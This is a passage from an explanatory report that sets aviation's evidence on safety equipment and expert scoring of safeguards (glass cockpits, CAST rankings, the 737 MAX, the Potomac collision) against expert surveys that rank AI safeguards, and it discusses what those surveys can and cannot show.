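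If the glass-cockpit aircraft in each group had had fatal accidents at the same rate as those with dials, they would have had about 71 instead of 59. This suggests that glass cockpits led to 17% fewer fatal accidents, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight. The comparison also assumes that aircraft of both types flew the same number of hours a year. Kenny judged the differences between displays to be minimal.

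In the larger Cessnas, fatal accidents caused by disorientation or by losing track of the aircraft's position were almost 40% less common with glass cockpits. These are the accidents that better displays ought to prevent, although there were only 17 in all. But takeoff and landing accidents were more common with glass cockpits in all three groups. Kenny suggests in AOPA's *Report compares glass, analog panel safety* that dials may be easier to read when speed and height are changing fast, or that pilots may be looking at the screens instead of out of the window.

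AOPA later withdrew the report and had not set a date for republishing it, so its exact figures should be treated with some caution. Its counts are still a good reason not to blame the displays for the higher fatal rate in the Board's study. More than half of the fatal accidents in glass-cockpit Cirrus and Columbia aircraft happened in daylight and clear weather, when pilots depend least on their instruments. A third of the fatal accidents involved stalls, a much larger share than in comparable older designs.

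Glass cockpits probably did not make flying much safer, at least in their first decade, as some people had expected. The displays may have prevented some accidents and caused others. In one case the Board described, a blocked air-pressure tube removed airspeed, height and climb information from the screen. In an older aircraft, it would have disabled only the airspeed dial. The pilot could see that a computer had failed but not why. US rules did not require training on the specific display a pilot would use, so poor preparation may have cancelled some of the benefit.

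### Capstone in Alaska

The FAA's Capstone programme in Alaska offers a chance to compare pilots' opinions of new equipment with the accident record of the aircraft that carried it. About 80% of Alaska's communities are not connected to the road system (KUCB, 2021), so people there depend on small aircraft that often fly low, in poor weather and near mountains. Around 2000 the FAA began putting satellite navigation and data links into 150 commercial aircraft in the Yukon-Kuskokwim delta, in southwest Alaska. It also added weather stations and ground equipment for tracking aircraft, and brought instrument approaches to more airports. The agency hoped to reduce mid-air collisions, crashes into terrain and accidents caused by weather.

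Researchers at the University of Alaska Anchorage and MITRE, a US research organisation, evaluated the programme. The pilots they surveyed generally thought the equipment improved safety. The accident rate of the equipped aircraft fell by 47% between 2000 and 2004, so the pilots appear to have been right that flying had become safer. We can't tell from their approval whether they expected a reduction of 10% or 90%, so this comparison tests only whether they were right about the direction of the change, not its size.

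The same programme also brought better weather reports and new instrument approaches, which could have helped pilots even without the new displays, so the 47% can't be credited to the cockpit equipment alone. The fleet was also small, at 150 aircraft. Suppose each flew 700 hours a year and the fleet had 5 accidents per 100,000 hours, one in five of them fatal. Over four years it would have about 21 accidents, and a fall to 11 would be fairly convincing. But only about four would be fatal, and chance alone would produce two or fewer almost a quarter of the time. The programme could therefore provide useful evidence about accidents in general but very little about deaths.

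Terrain crashes continued in the region. In 2016 a Hageland Aviation flight from Quinhagak to Togiak hit a mountain, although the pilot was experienced and had flown the route before. According to KYUK's *Report In On Hageland Crash Near Togiak* (2018), Alaska still had the highest small-plane accident rates in the country. The NTSB's investigation raised the familiar problem that small aircraft in Alaska routinely fly lower than terrain warnings were designed for, so the alarm sounds on ordinary flights and crews have a reason to silence it. In 2021 the FAA recommended better weather information and wider use of safety technology in the state. Aviation experts told KUCB that the plan was a significant step but not enough to reduce the rate of fatal crashes.

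## How aviation experts scored safeguards before adopting them

Researchers can compare accident rates only after enough aircraft carry a piece of equipment. People have to decide which safeguards to buy or require before then, and in American aviation they have often done so by asking experts to score the options. This is the closest precedent for surveys that rank AI safeguards before anyone has tested them in deployment.

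The scoring system belongs to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a voluntary group of airlines, manufacturers, pilots' unions and government agencies. They formed the team in 1997, after US airlines had 13 major fatal accidents that killed 841 people in 30 months. CAST adopted a White House commission's goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% within ten years. Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part in CAST's work, tells its history in AeroSafety World (2007).

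### From past accidents to a ranked list

CAST assigned each type of accident to two teams. An analysis team worked out what might have prevented past accidents, and an implementation team decided which of those ideas to pursue. The first analysis team studied ten well-documented crashes into terrain. For each crash, it wrote out the chain of events and looked for every point where someone did the wrong thing or failed to do the right one, including some problems the official investigators had not noted. It then proposed safeguards against each problem and estimated how effective they would be.

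A second analysis team did the same for accidents during approach and landing, and came up with 192 proposals. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *Approach and Landing Accident Reduction (ALAR) Joint Safety Implementation Team (JSIT)* (2001) reports that the analysis team rated the effectiveness of 171 of them from 0 to 6, based on how well each would have prevented the accidents the team had studied. Eight of those scored zero. The other 21 proposals had no rating, including one for reporting safety problems without blame.

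Small groups from the implementation team then gave each proposal a feasibility score from 1 to 3. This was the average of six scores, which covered technology, cost, daily operations, schedule, regulation and public acceptance. The whole team reviewed the scores and changed some of them to reach a consensus. It then multiplied the two numbers:

priority = effectiveness × feasibility

After sorting the results, the team chose a cutoff of 5.1. A safeguard with an effectiveness of 3 and a feasibility of 2 scores 6 and passes, while one with an effectiveness of 2 and a feasibility of 2.5 scores 5 and fails.

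The team had grouped the proposals into 20 projects, and it gave high priority to the 13 that contained at least one passing safeguard. CAST was already carrying out several of these because of its work on terrain crashes. It sent one for more research and went ahead with five as new projects.

Here are some of the scores. The team multiplied unrounded figures, so a few products differ slightly from what the rounded figures would give.

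| Safeguard | Effectiveness | Feasibility | Product | Passed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checklists that put critical items first | 5 | 2.8 | 14.2 | Yes |
| Cockpit displays with a computer-generated view outside | 5 | 2.3 | 11.7 | Yes |
| Terrain warning in all aircraft | 5 | 2.2 | 10.8 | Yes |
| Correct servicing of nose-wheel struts for cold weather | 1.7 | 3 | 5.1 | Yes |
| Tests on the final version of a component | 2.8 | 1.7 | 4.7 | No |
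| Regular training in crew cooperation | 1.4 | 2.8 | 4.0 | No |
| Fewer nuisance warnings from terrain equipment | 2.1 | 1.7 | 3.5 | No |

### What the ranking can and cannot tell a reader

The final order depends partly on how easily each safeguard could be put in place. The experts thought that testing the final version of a component would prevent more accidents than servicing nose-wheel struts, but strut servicing passed because any airline could do it properly straight away. This is a sensible way to decide what to do next, but the list doesn't show which safeguards the experts thought would work best.

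Small changes in scores near the cutoff could also reverse a decision. Raising one of the six feasibility scores by a point adds about 0.17 to the feasibility average, enough to have lifted component testing from 4.7 to 5.1. The hospital teams that multiplied scores for severity, probability and detection had the same problem. The effectiveness scores were also coarse. Of the 46 safeguards that reached the cutoff, 16 had an effectiveness score of exactly 2.1, so feasibility alone determined how those 16 ranked against one another.

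The choice of cutoff also involved judgement. A later team, studying crews who lose track of their aircraft's attitude or speed, used the same method with a cutoff of 4.7 (Commercial Aviation Safety Team, *Airplane State Awareness Joint Safety Implementation Team Final Report*, 2014). It chose that number partly because of a natural gap in the scores, and partly because it wanted a reasonable balance between design, training and operations, and a pass rate similar to that of earlier teams.

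A more serious problem is that the experts knew how each accident had ended when they scored the safeguards. Anaesthetists had a similar problem when they read malpractice files to judge which injuries a monitor would have prevented. Experts who know the full sequence of events can easily see where an alarm would have interrupted it, but find it harder to imagine the crew ignoring the alarm because it had sounded falsely the week before. Scoring against accidents also leaves out the flights on which a safeguard would cause problems. However, scoring against particular accidents forces experts to explain how a safeguard would have helped, which a general question about its effectiveness does not.

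Terrain warning came third on the list, and the accident records that followed support the experts' high opinion of it. Every crew resource management safeguard rated in the project fell below the cutoff. The experts thought such training was easy to provide, but gave the two highest-ranked items effectiveness scores of only 1.4 and 1.3. Those low scores are compatible with the research, in which the training changed how crews behaved but nobody could establish how many crashes it prevented. That research doesn't show that the effect on crashes was small, though, so only the score for terrain warning has much support from measurement.

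Crew resource management nevertheless remained on the list of topics for flight-crew training in 2001. By 2014 CAST had studied 18 accidents and incidents in which crews lost control or nearly did. It found that teamwork had often failed when crews needed it most, and recommended revising the training. The effectiveness score of 1.4 was therefore an opinion about one set of approach and landing accidents, and the same experts might have scored the training quite differently against another set.

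### A calculated reduction and a recorded one

People quote two easily confused figures for CAST's success. The first is a 73% reduction in risk by 2007. Matthews opens his article by saying that the risk of fatal accidents in the United States fell by that much, but his later account makes clear that a CAST team calculated the figure from expert estimates.

The team weighted each past accident in its data by severity and estimated how much each safety project would have reduced the risk of that accident. It then adjusted for how widely airlines had adopted the projects by 2007. Suppose the data contained two equally severe crashes, and experts judge that a new device would have had an 80% chance of preventing the first and no chance of preventing the second. The device would remove 40% of the total risk if every aircraft carried it, so if half the fleet carries it, the estimated reduction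 in total risk is 20%. The calculation uses no data on later accidents, so the estimate would be the same even if the device turned out to be useless.

The second figure does come from the fatality record. According to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018), the fatality risk in US commercial aviation fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. The agency attributes the drop to CAST's work together with new aircraft, new regulations and other activities.

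The two figures would be close under quite different assumptions about what CAST achieved, so the second does not confirm the first. A fall of 83% leaves 17% of the original risk. If CAST's projects had cut the risk by 73%, everything else would have needed to cut the remainder by only 37%. If the projects had cut it by 50%, everything else would have needed to cut the remainder by 66%. Either is believable, because new aircraft were entering service and regulations were changing throughout the decade.

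Luck also affects the measured change in accidents. CAST began after unusually bad years, so accidents would probably have become less frequent even if it had done nothing. CAST reduced this problem by measuring its progress against ten years of accidents, from 1987 to 1996, although that period includes most of the bad years. The end date can matter as much as the start. In February 2009, a Colgan Air turboprop crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people. Those deaths would have counted if the measurement period had ended one year later.

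The experts may still have been right. Deaths fell substantially, and CAST's projects addressed the kinds of accident that had killed the most people. The record suggests that the changes worked as a group, but we can't tell from it whether a safeguard with an effectiveness score of 5 did more good than one with a score of 2.

Checking the individual scores would require measured effects for many safeguards, including ones that scored badly. The closest evidence in Matthews's article is a chart of turbulence accidents, from which he concludes that CAST's projects appear to have reduced them. The chart counts actual harm, but it only allows a before-and-after comparison for a group of projects. CAST had less reason to adopt the low-scoring safeguards, but the 2001 team noted that other organisations were already working on most of the proposals it had passed over, so a fair test of the ranking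 may still be possible.

CAST's 2014 team made a forecast that is easier to check against later events. It predicted that its 11 recommended measures would cut the risk of accidents from lost awareness in the United States by about 70% by 2018 and 80% by 2025. But such accidents are rare, so even this forecast is hard to test. Suppose there would otherwise have been two in a decade. With an 80% reduction, the chance of a decade without any is 67%, compared with 14% if the measures do nothing. A decade without any would be fairly good evidence that the measures help. It would be only weak evidence that the forecast was right rather than much too high, because the chance would still be 37% with a 50% reduction.

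The 2014 team estimated that the benefits of its measures would be six to ten times their cost. Even if the experts had overestimated the benefits fivefold, the package as a whole would still have been worth buying. Accurate estimates matter much more when the expected benefits only just exceed the costs.

### Watching a safeguard after adoption

CAST has an advantage over a survey because its members can keep monitoring a safeguard after airlines adopt it. The FAA gives terrain warning as an example. Pilots' voluntary reports showed that the equipment sometimes sounded when the aircraft was in no danger, and that pilots were becoming desensitised to it. Analysts combined data from many airlines to find what triggered these alerts. CAST then adopted two more measures to reduce them, and pilots reported fewer afterwards.

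CAST's experts had foreseen a very similar problem, although the FAA calls this one unforeseen. Their 2001 list included reducing nuisance warnings from the older type of terrain equipment, and they scored that measure 3.5, well below the cutoff. Other measures may have been more urgent at the time, but the score was a poor guide to how much attention the problem would eventually need, and only reports from real flights made that clear.

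The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation—Report 2* (2024) examines how well the FAA does this kind of monitoring. Its expert committee distinguishes assessing a technology's risks before it enters service from *safety assurance*, which means collecting and analyzing data afterwards. Safety assurance is necessary however well the risks were assessed beforehand, because some hazards appear only in real operations, and others develop over years or decades as conditions change around a technology that used to be safe.

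The committee found that the aviation industry gathers extensive data on known hazards. It was less satisfied with the methods for predicting hazards from technologies too new for past data to be much guide. It knew of no recent research by federal agencies on applying modern data analysis to the full range of aviation safety monitoring, and outside researchers cannot easily do this work because the data are sensitive and seldom public. The committee recommended that companies proposing these new technologies be required to show that they will collect suitable data and can analyse them.

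These conclusions concern new kinds of aircraft and operations, and the committee did not assess CAST's scores. But they suggest that the scoring method is weakest for hazards that have not yet caused a crash. Experts can say a good deal about a safeguard against a familiar kind of crash because they can work through past accidents, but these hazards have no accidents to study. The committee thought that even the best risk assessment before adoption can miss something that only experience will reveal.

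### An instruction to pilots after the first 737 MAX crash

In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had led a piece of software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. While Boeing worked on new software, the FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying and relied on an instruction telling pilots to follow an existing emergency procedure if the same thing happened. They were to switch off the electric motor that MCAS used to move the horizontal stabiliser on the tail, and adjust the stabiliser by hand.

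FAA analysts estimated in December 2018 that, without a permanent fix, the fault would cause about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, which they expected to grow to 4,800 aircraft and last about 45 years. A US House committee made the analysis public a year later. The committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, said the FAA had assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly within ten seconds.

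Even with fifteen crashes expected in total, the estimate implied a small risk from waiting a few months to ground the aircraft. If each aircraft flew for 30 years, the fleet would accumulate 144,000 years of service, with one crash for every 9,600 years. About 350 of the aircraft were flying at the time, so the chance of a crash in the next four months would have been about 1%.

A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia four months after the FAA's instruction, killing 157 people. Another false sensor reading had set off MCAS. The pilots did switch off the motor, but they could not move the stabiliser back by hand at the speed they were flying. Power to the motor later returned, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Investigators from different countries disagreed about how much the crew's handling of the aircraft contributed, including the decision to leave the engines at high power.

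If 99 in 100 crews really could have coped, there was only a 1% chance that the first crew known to face the fault after the instruction would lose the aircraft. One crew is too few to estimate what share would have failed, but the assumption was probably too optimistic. If ten crews in 100 failed instead of one, the same calculation would give 150 crashes instead of 15.

The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing's original tests had not reproduced the other alarms that a failed sensor triggers, so the test pilots had an easier task than a real crew would. The FAA's analysts could also have found reason for doubt in the record of collision warnings. Radar recordings from European airspace indicate that crews follow these warnings much less reliably than pilots estimate, even though the instruction is a single spoken command that they have practised.

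### Visual separation at Washington

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River beside Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. The helicopter was following a published route along the river, and the jet was about to land on runway 33. The control tower was relying on *visual separation* to keep them apart. Under this procedure, a pilot tells the controller they can see the other aircraft, then takes responsibility for avoiding it and decides how much distance to leave. Under the standard rules, the controller would have had to keep the aircraft 1.5 miles apart horizontally or 500 feet apart vertically.

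The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) listed "overreliance on visual separation" among the causes. Investigators also blamed the FAA for putting a helicopter route so close to a runway approach and for failing to act on warnings about it.

Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, gave Congress the investigators' analysis in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026). Controllers had a practical reason to favour visual separation, because applying the standard distances would often have meant making helicopters wait and sometimes sending airliners around for another landing attempt. It also seemed to work. The investigators thought that each uneventful pass strengthened the controllers' expectation that the helicopter would stay clear, and made it harder for them to notice when one did not.

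Between January 2018 and February 2025, helicopters on the airport's two river routes came within 1,000 feet of an aeroplane 4,067 times, and within 500 feet 348 times. If one in every 4,000 encounters within 1,000 feet ended in a collision, we would expect about one collision in those seven years, but there would still be a 37% chance of none. Controllers could therefore have gone seven years without an accident even if the risk was unacceptably high.

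Some of the trouble was that pilots did not always follow the procedure. They were supposed to identify the other aircraft before asking for visual separation, but an Army instructor told investigators that he sometimes replied before he had spotted distant traffic. On the night of the collision, the helicopter's instructor pilot twice told the controller that he had the jet in sight. He was probably looking at a different aircraft. Several were approaching the main runway at the time, and only 5–7% of northbound arrivals used runway 33.

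But better discipline would not have made the method safe. An aircraft on a collision course hardly moves across the other pilot's view, and at night its lights can disappear among those of a city. In one model based on test flights, which assumes daylight and a closing speed of 120 knots, a pilot's chance of having seen the other aircraft reaches 85% only 12 seconds before impact.

People who worked at the airport had recognised the danger. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, a group of tower controllers proposed moving or removing that part of the route. The FAA did neither, and the controllers recalled getting little explanation. The group also asked the agency to mark on the helicopter chart the places with a high risk of conflict. The FAA refused, saying that "hotspots" referred to hazards on the ground.

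Anyone could have found the problem without accident data by comparing the helicopter route with the approach path. A helicopter flying over the eastern shoreline at the route's maximum height of 200 feet would pass about 75 feet below a jet on a normal approach to runway 33. Investigators checked 523 helicopter flights along this part of the route and found that 260 had exceeded the maximum at some point. FAA rules required an annual review of the route, but the agency could produce no record of one.

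The FAA also had an automated system that searched flight data for risky events, and it produced 874 reports for the area around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. Staff reviewed the reports and classified none as a near collision, although pilots and controllers were reporting close calls over the same period. The reviewers had concentrated on whether anyone had broken a rule, and one manager admitted that two reviewers might judge the chance of a collision in the same event differently. The FAA's own risk policy ranks judgement below both analysis and observed data because judgement has the largest margin of error.

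Investigators had an advantage over those reviewers because they knew which airport and runway to examine. Other busy airports may have many close encounters and never have a collision, so the counts alone did not prove that an accident was coming. But the controllers gave their warning more than a decade before the crash, so some of the experts had judged the safeguard correctly. Their opinion had little influence on the officials who could have moved the route. The FAA removed that stretch of the route from the charts six weeks after the collision.

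## Surveys that rank AI safeguards

The aviation experts at CAST scored each safeguard against crashes that had already happened. AI experts can't do this for the disasters that worry them most, because those disasters have not occurred. Researchers have instead asked them general questions about safeguards, and the wording of each question limits what the answers can show.

### Asking what companies should do

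In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett and colleagues (2023) asked experts how far they agreed that leading AI companies should adopt each of 50 practices. They invited 92 people and 51 replied, about half of them from those companies. For the average practice, 85% agreed. Agreement reached 98% for several, including assessing a model's risks before release and having outsiders audit it. Only 4.5% of all ratings expressed disagreement.

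Schuett and colleagues suspect that their abstract wording raised agreement. An audit is easy to support when nobody has specified who will examine what. They also did not ask experts for their reasons. One expert might support a practice because it could prevent a disaster, another because it is cheap, and a third because responsible companies do such things. The answers show which practices experts supported in 2023, but they are weak evidence of how much harm experts expected each practice to prevent.

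### Asking whether a safeguard reduces risk

Uuk and colleagues asked about risk directly. All 27 of their safeguards were measures that developers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind popular chatbots, could take. The survey covered four kinds of *systemic risk*, the EU AI Act's term for large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society from the most capable of these models. The four were disruption of critical sectors such as digital infrastructure, damage to democratic processes, threats to public safety such as biological and nuclear weapons, and harmful discrimination.

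For each safeguard and each risk, respondents rated how strongly they agreed that the safeguard "would effectively reduce" the risk, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They could also answer "I don't know" or "not feasible". They had to assume that the law required the safeguard, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it.

Uuk and colleagues approached 303 experts, partly through their own professional networks; 76 completed the survey and another 29 started it but did not finish. Only six respondents (7.9%) worked in industry, compared with 17.2% of those approached. The researchers think that they may therefore have missed practical knowledge of how safeguards work inside companies, and that academics and people at non-profits may worry more about AI than people in industry do. But the shortage of industry respondents did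 not necessarily inflate the ratings, since employees of AI companies in the 2023 survey agreed with the proposed practices more strongly than academics or people at non-profits did.

Uuk and colleagues recommended eight safeguards as priorities. The share of experts who agreed that each would work varied by kind of risk, and the table gives the lowest and highest shares.

| Safeguard | Lowest agreement | Highest agreement |
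|---|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70% | 91% |
| Risk assessments before release | 70% | 86% |
| Third-party audits before release | 62% | 87% |
| Outside checks on how a company tests its models | 63% | 83% |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66% | 75% |
| Risk committees and similar governance structures | 59% | 79% |
| Filtering dangerous requests and outputs | 51% | 84% |
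| Limits that halt development if a model is too dangerous | 51% | 78% |

The top safeguards scored too close together to rank with any confidence. Among 76 people, a gap of four percentage points is only three answers. The ratings for each risk include all respondents, whatever their field. Only 12 of the 76 specialised in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, so most ratings for those risks came from people who worked in other areas.

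The variation within a row can be more informative. Agreement about filtering ranged from 51% to 84%, and the respondents' comments suggest why. A filter can look for malware or the genetic sequence of a virus, but biased answers and threats to democracy are much harder to define. Anyone can examine that argument without trusting the person who made it.

Several respondents argued for incident reporting by comparing it to successful reporting systems in aviation. CAST's experience partly supports the comparison, since pilots' voluntary reports revealed that terrain warnings were sounding unnecessarily. But reports help only if someone can find the cause of a problem and fix it. Some respondents doubted that companies could even define a reportable incident for some AI risks.

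High agreement across the whole list is also less impressive than it looks, because Uuk and colleagues had removed most of the bad ideas before anyone rated them. They chose the 27 safeguards by looking for earlier expert recommendations and a plausible link to lower risk. CAST's analysts worked from a less selective list and scored some of the proposals zero for effectiveness.

### What 90% agreement can mean

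Suppose 90 of 100 experts agree that a safeguard would effectively reduce a risk. All 90 may expect it to cut the risk by 60%, or they may all expect a cut of 2% and consider that effective. The survey result is the same in both cases. Counting only those who "strongly agree" doesn't show how large an effect they expect either, because an expert can be very sure that a safeguard has a small effect.

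Ranking safeguards by the share of experts who agree can put them in the wrong order, even if every expert's private estimate is reasonable. Suppose there are two safeguards, and experts agree whenever they expect a safeguard to cut risk by at least 5%.

| Safeguard | Experts who agree | Cut they expect | Cut the others expect | Average expected cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90 of 100 | 5% | 0% | 4.5% |
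| Y | 60 of 100 | 50% | 0% | 30% |

X ranks first by agreement, but on average the experts expect Y to reduce the risk nearly seven times as much as X does. A survey that ranks safeguards by agreement tends to place those that nearly everyone considers at least slightly useful above those that some experts consider powerful and others useless.

Uuk and colleagues also asked each expert to choose the ten safeguards that would work best in combination. This is a better test of priorities, because choosing one safeguard means leaving out another. If everyone picked ten of the 27 safeguards at random, each would appear in about 37% of the lists. Third-party audits appeared in almost two-thirds, well above chance. All eight recommended safeguards appeared in more than 40% of the lists, but that threshold is only slightly above chance.

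The order also differed from that of a small trial run before the main survey. Fifteen people at an AI safety workshop in California rated 37 safeguards by how effective each was likely to be over the next five years. No safeguard was rated "extremely effective" by a majority. Limits that would halt development came first, and incident reporting, which led the main survey, was not in the top five. Risk assessments and audits did well in both surveys. The surveys had different participants and lists of safeguards as well as different questions, so the change in wording may not explain the different order.

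### Assuming that everyone does the job well

Uuk and colleagues told respondents to assume good execution because they wanted opinions about the safeguards apart from the difficulty of enforcing them. This makes the answers easier to compare, but they don't account for the gap between good and actual execution, which regulators have to deal with.

The ranking would stay the same in ordinary use if every safeguard lost the same proportion of its effect, but it can change if some lose more than others. Suppose one safeguard cuts a risk by 40% when companies carry it out well but keeps only a quarter of that effect in practice, while another cuts the risk by 20% and keeps three-quarters. The first is twice as effective under the survey's assumption that companies carry out safeguards well, but in practice it cuts the risk by 10% and the second cuts it by 15%.

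Execution probably varies this much among AI safeguards. Bengio and colleagues cite a study which found that AI companies fulfilled some of their earlier voluntary commitments more fully than others. A legal requirement might make companies more consistent, but the Australian nurses were required to double-check, and hardly any of their checks were independent.

Some respondents objected that the assumption contained significant "ifs", and Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overestimated the practical effect of some safeguards. The comments suggest that others did not fully accept the assumption when they answered. Several doubted that a company under competitive pressure would stop work on a model that crossed an agreed limit. Another had seen financial firms get around governance structures like those on the list. If such doubts lowered some ratings, the results mix opinions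 about ideal and ordinary safeguards in unknown proportions.

Respondents were to choose "not feasible" only if the science or technology was too immature, so the option did not capture doubts about execution. At least 91% considered each safeguard feasible in this sense. CAST's feasibility scores also took account of cost and other practical obstacles. In the AI survey, an expert who thought a safeguard would be ruinously expensive could say so only in a comment.

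### Catastrophic risks with and without mitigation

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a larger and more recent survey, asked for probabilities. It was a *Delphi study*, in which experts answer in rounds and may revise their answers after seeing the group's anonymous answers and reasons. Of the 272 experts from 37 countries who took part, 214 completed all three rounds in late 2025. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 of them judged each risk.

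For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that AI might cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something harder to count, such as democracy.

The experts estimated the chance of catastrophe from each of 24 risks under two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue as they are and add no new safeguards specific to AI. The average estimate was above 10% for 18 of the risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", organisations and governments make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address the risks. The average estimate was then above 10% for only five risks, though it remained above 5% for all 24.

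The table shows how far the estimates fell for four of the risks with the most severe expected harm. The reductions are approximate because the figures in the third column are rounded.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations | Proportional reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
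| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

These answers show how much the experts thought risk would fall, which a percentage of experts who agree does not. The experts apparently believed that sensible efforts would remove roughly two-fifths to three-fifths of the chance of catastrophe from these risks. The fall from 18 risks to five is a less useful summary because it depends on where the threshold is set. With mitigations, the risk that AI systems pursue goals in conflict with human ones was at 9% and the risk from inequality and unemployment was at 11%, which is hardly a meaningful difference. Saeri and colleagues say they use 10% only as a reference level, and that small changes in their definitions of harm could move a risk across it.

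The study cannot rank individual safeguards, because its description of "pragmatic mitigations" did not name any. One expert may have pictured compulsory audits and another tighter controls on laboratories. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this, but they kept the description short because a more specific one, such as a share of national income to spend on safety, might have anchored people on a number whose practical meaning nobody knew. The wording also implies some success, since an effort that achieves nothing is not cost-effective.

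Comparing risks doesn't show which safeguards work either. The estimates fell furthest for some of the risks with the highest initial estimates. Experts may have thought those risks were easier to reduce, known of safeguards already on the way, or had more room to lower a high number. Saeri and colleagues could not separate these explanations. They did not ask which safeguards would work, and they suggest a separate Delphi study of that question.

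They also warn that their experts are specialists in AI risk without a proven record in forecasting. Such specialists often give higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do, and those who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be especially worried. Exaggeration may distort the proportional reductions less than the probabilities themselves. An expert who estimates twice the true chance of catastrophe in both scenarios will still get the proportional reduction right.

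### Forecasting an epidemic with named safeguards

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), a Forecasting Research Institute study, defined both the harm and the safeguard more precisely. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) for the chance that humans would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people.

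The median expert put this chance at 0.3%. The median rose to 1.25% when participants imagined that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make living influenza virus, and fell to 0.4% when they imagined that safeguards were also in place. In that scenario, AI companies kept their most advanced models on their own systems and protected them against *jailbreaking*, which means tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions. The law also required companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders.

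The experts therefore expected the safeguards to cut the total risk by about 68%, and to remove about 89% of the risk that AI had added. A government can compare these figures with the cost of the safeguards, which it can't do with a statement that 84% of experts agree. Experts can also account for poor execution in their answers, for example by forecasting a higher risk of epidemics if they expect some DNA companies to screen carelessly.

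The 0.4% figure covers the safeguards together, so it can't be used to rank model protections and DNA screening. A conditional forecast may also differ from the safeguard's effect. Governments that pass a screening law may also be more careful about laboratories and disease surveillance, and experts who imagine a world with the law may imagine that extra care too. Some of the drop from 1.25% to 0.4% could then be due to these other precautions rather than the named safeguards.

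Events in 2028 will provide almost no evidence of whether these forecasts were right, because the chance of a year without such an epidemic is nearly 99% if the risk is 1.25% and 99.6% if it is 0.4%. Forecasts about AI's biological abilities are easier to check, and they have been wrong in both directions. The median participant expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test only after 2030, but a model had done so by April 2025. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that in a later trial AI helped novices in the laboratory much less than forecasters had expected.

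### From survey to policy

Uuk and colleagues had in mind the guidance that the EU was preparing on how developers of the most capable models should comply with the AI Act. They concluded that regulation should require independent audits and strong reporting systems. But they also warned that agreement that a safeguard is effective is not an endorsement of adopting it, because they did not fully consider costs or side effects. This caveat weakens their recommendation, since a legislator who knows that most experts expect audits to help still doesn't know whether audits are worth their cost, or whether the same money would do more good elsewhere.

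Later researchers have reused the surveys as sources of ideas. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) catalogues 831 proposed safeguards from 13 documents, including the surveys from 2023 and 2024. This is sensible because a catalogue needs good coverage and does not depend on the ratings. But a safeguard that appears in several of these documents has not necessarily passed several tests. Uuk and colleagues chose their 27 safeguards from a long list that begins with the 50 practices from the 2023 survey, so the two surveys partly asked about the same ideas.

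The Delphi results have been used to argue for stronger rules. MIT's public summary, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, says that most established frameworks for managing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable and require action. This argument requires the probabilities to be only roughly right. If the true chance of a million deaths were a tenth of what the experts estimated, it would still justify considerable effort. The estimates are much less useful for deciding what that effort should be.

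Officials who have to make that decision still have little evidence on which safeguards work. One reason is that there are few shared ways to measure how safeguards perform in real use, as the second update to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes. If officials ignore the surveys, they still have to rely on someone's opinion, perhaps that of a few advisers or of the companies themselves. A survey at least records what many people think, and others can check who was asked and what the questions were. In DellaVigna and Pope's experiment, the experts' average forecast also beat nearly all the individual ones, which gives some reason to prefer a group.

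Experts' reasons may be more useful than their ratings. Uuk and colleagues collected about 120 pages of comments, many of which describe how a safeguard could fail. Respondents pointed out that someone planning serious misuse can wait until a gradual release reaches the whole public, that companies assessing their own models have an interest in releasing them, and that identity checks on users do little about models people can run on their own computers. A regulator can check a proposed rule for each of these weaknesses before adopting it, without knowing how many experts agreed.

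## Incident reporting, outside audits and approval before use

AI experts gave some of their highest ratings to incident reporting, outside audits and risk assessments before release. Medicine and aviation have used loosely similar measures for decades. Hospital and airline audits examine an organisation, while an AI audit may examine a single model. The closest equivalent to a risk assessment before release is a regulator's approval of a medical device, which is stricter because the regulator can refuse approval.

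### Confidential reports in aviation

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* traces the US Aviation Safety Reporting System to an incident in October 1974, which United Airlines discussed only internally. Less than two months later, a TWA jet crashed in similar circumstances. The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, and NASA took over handling the reports a year later.

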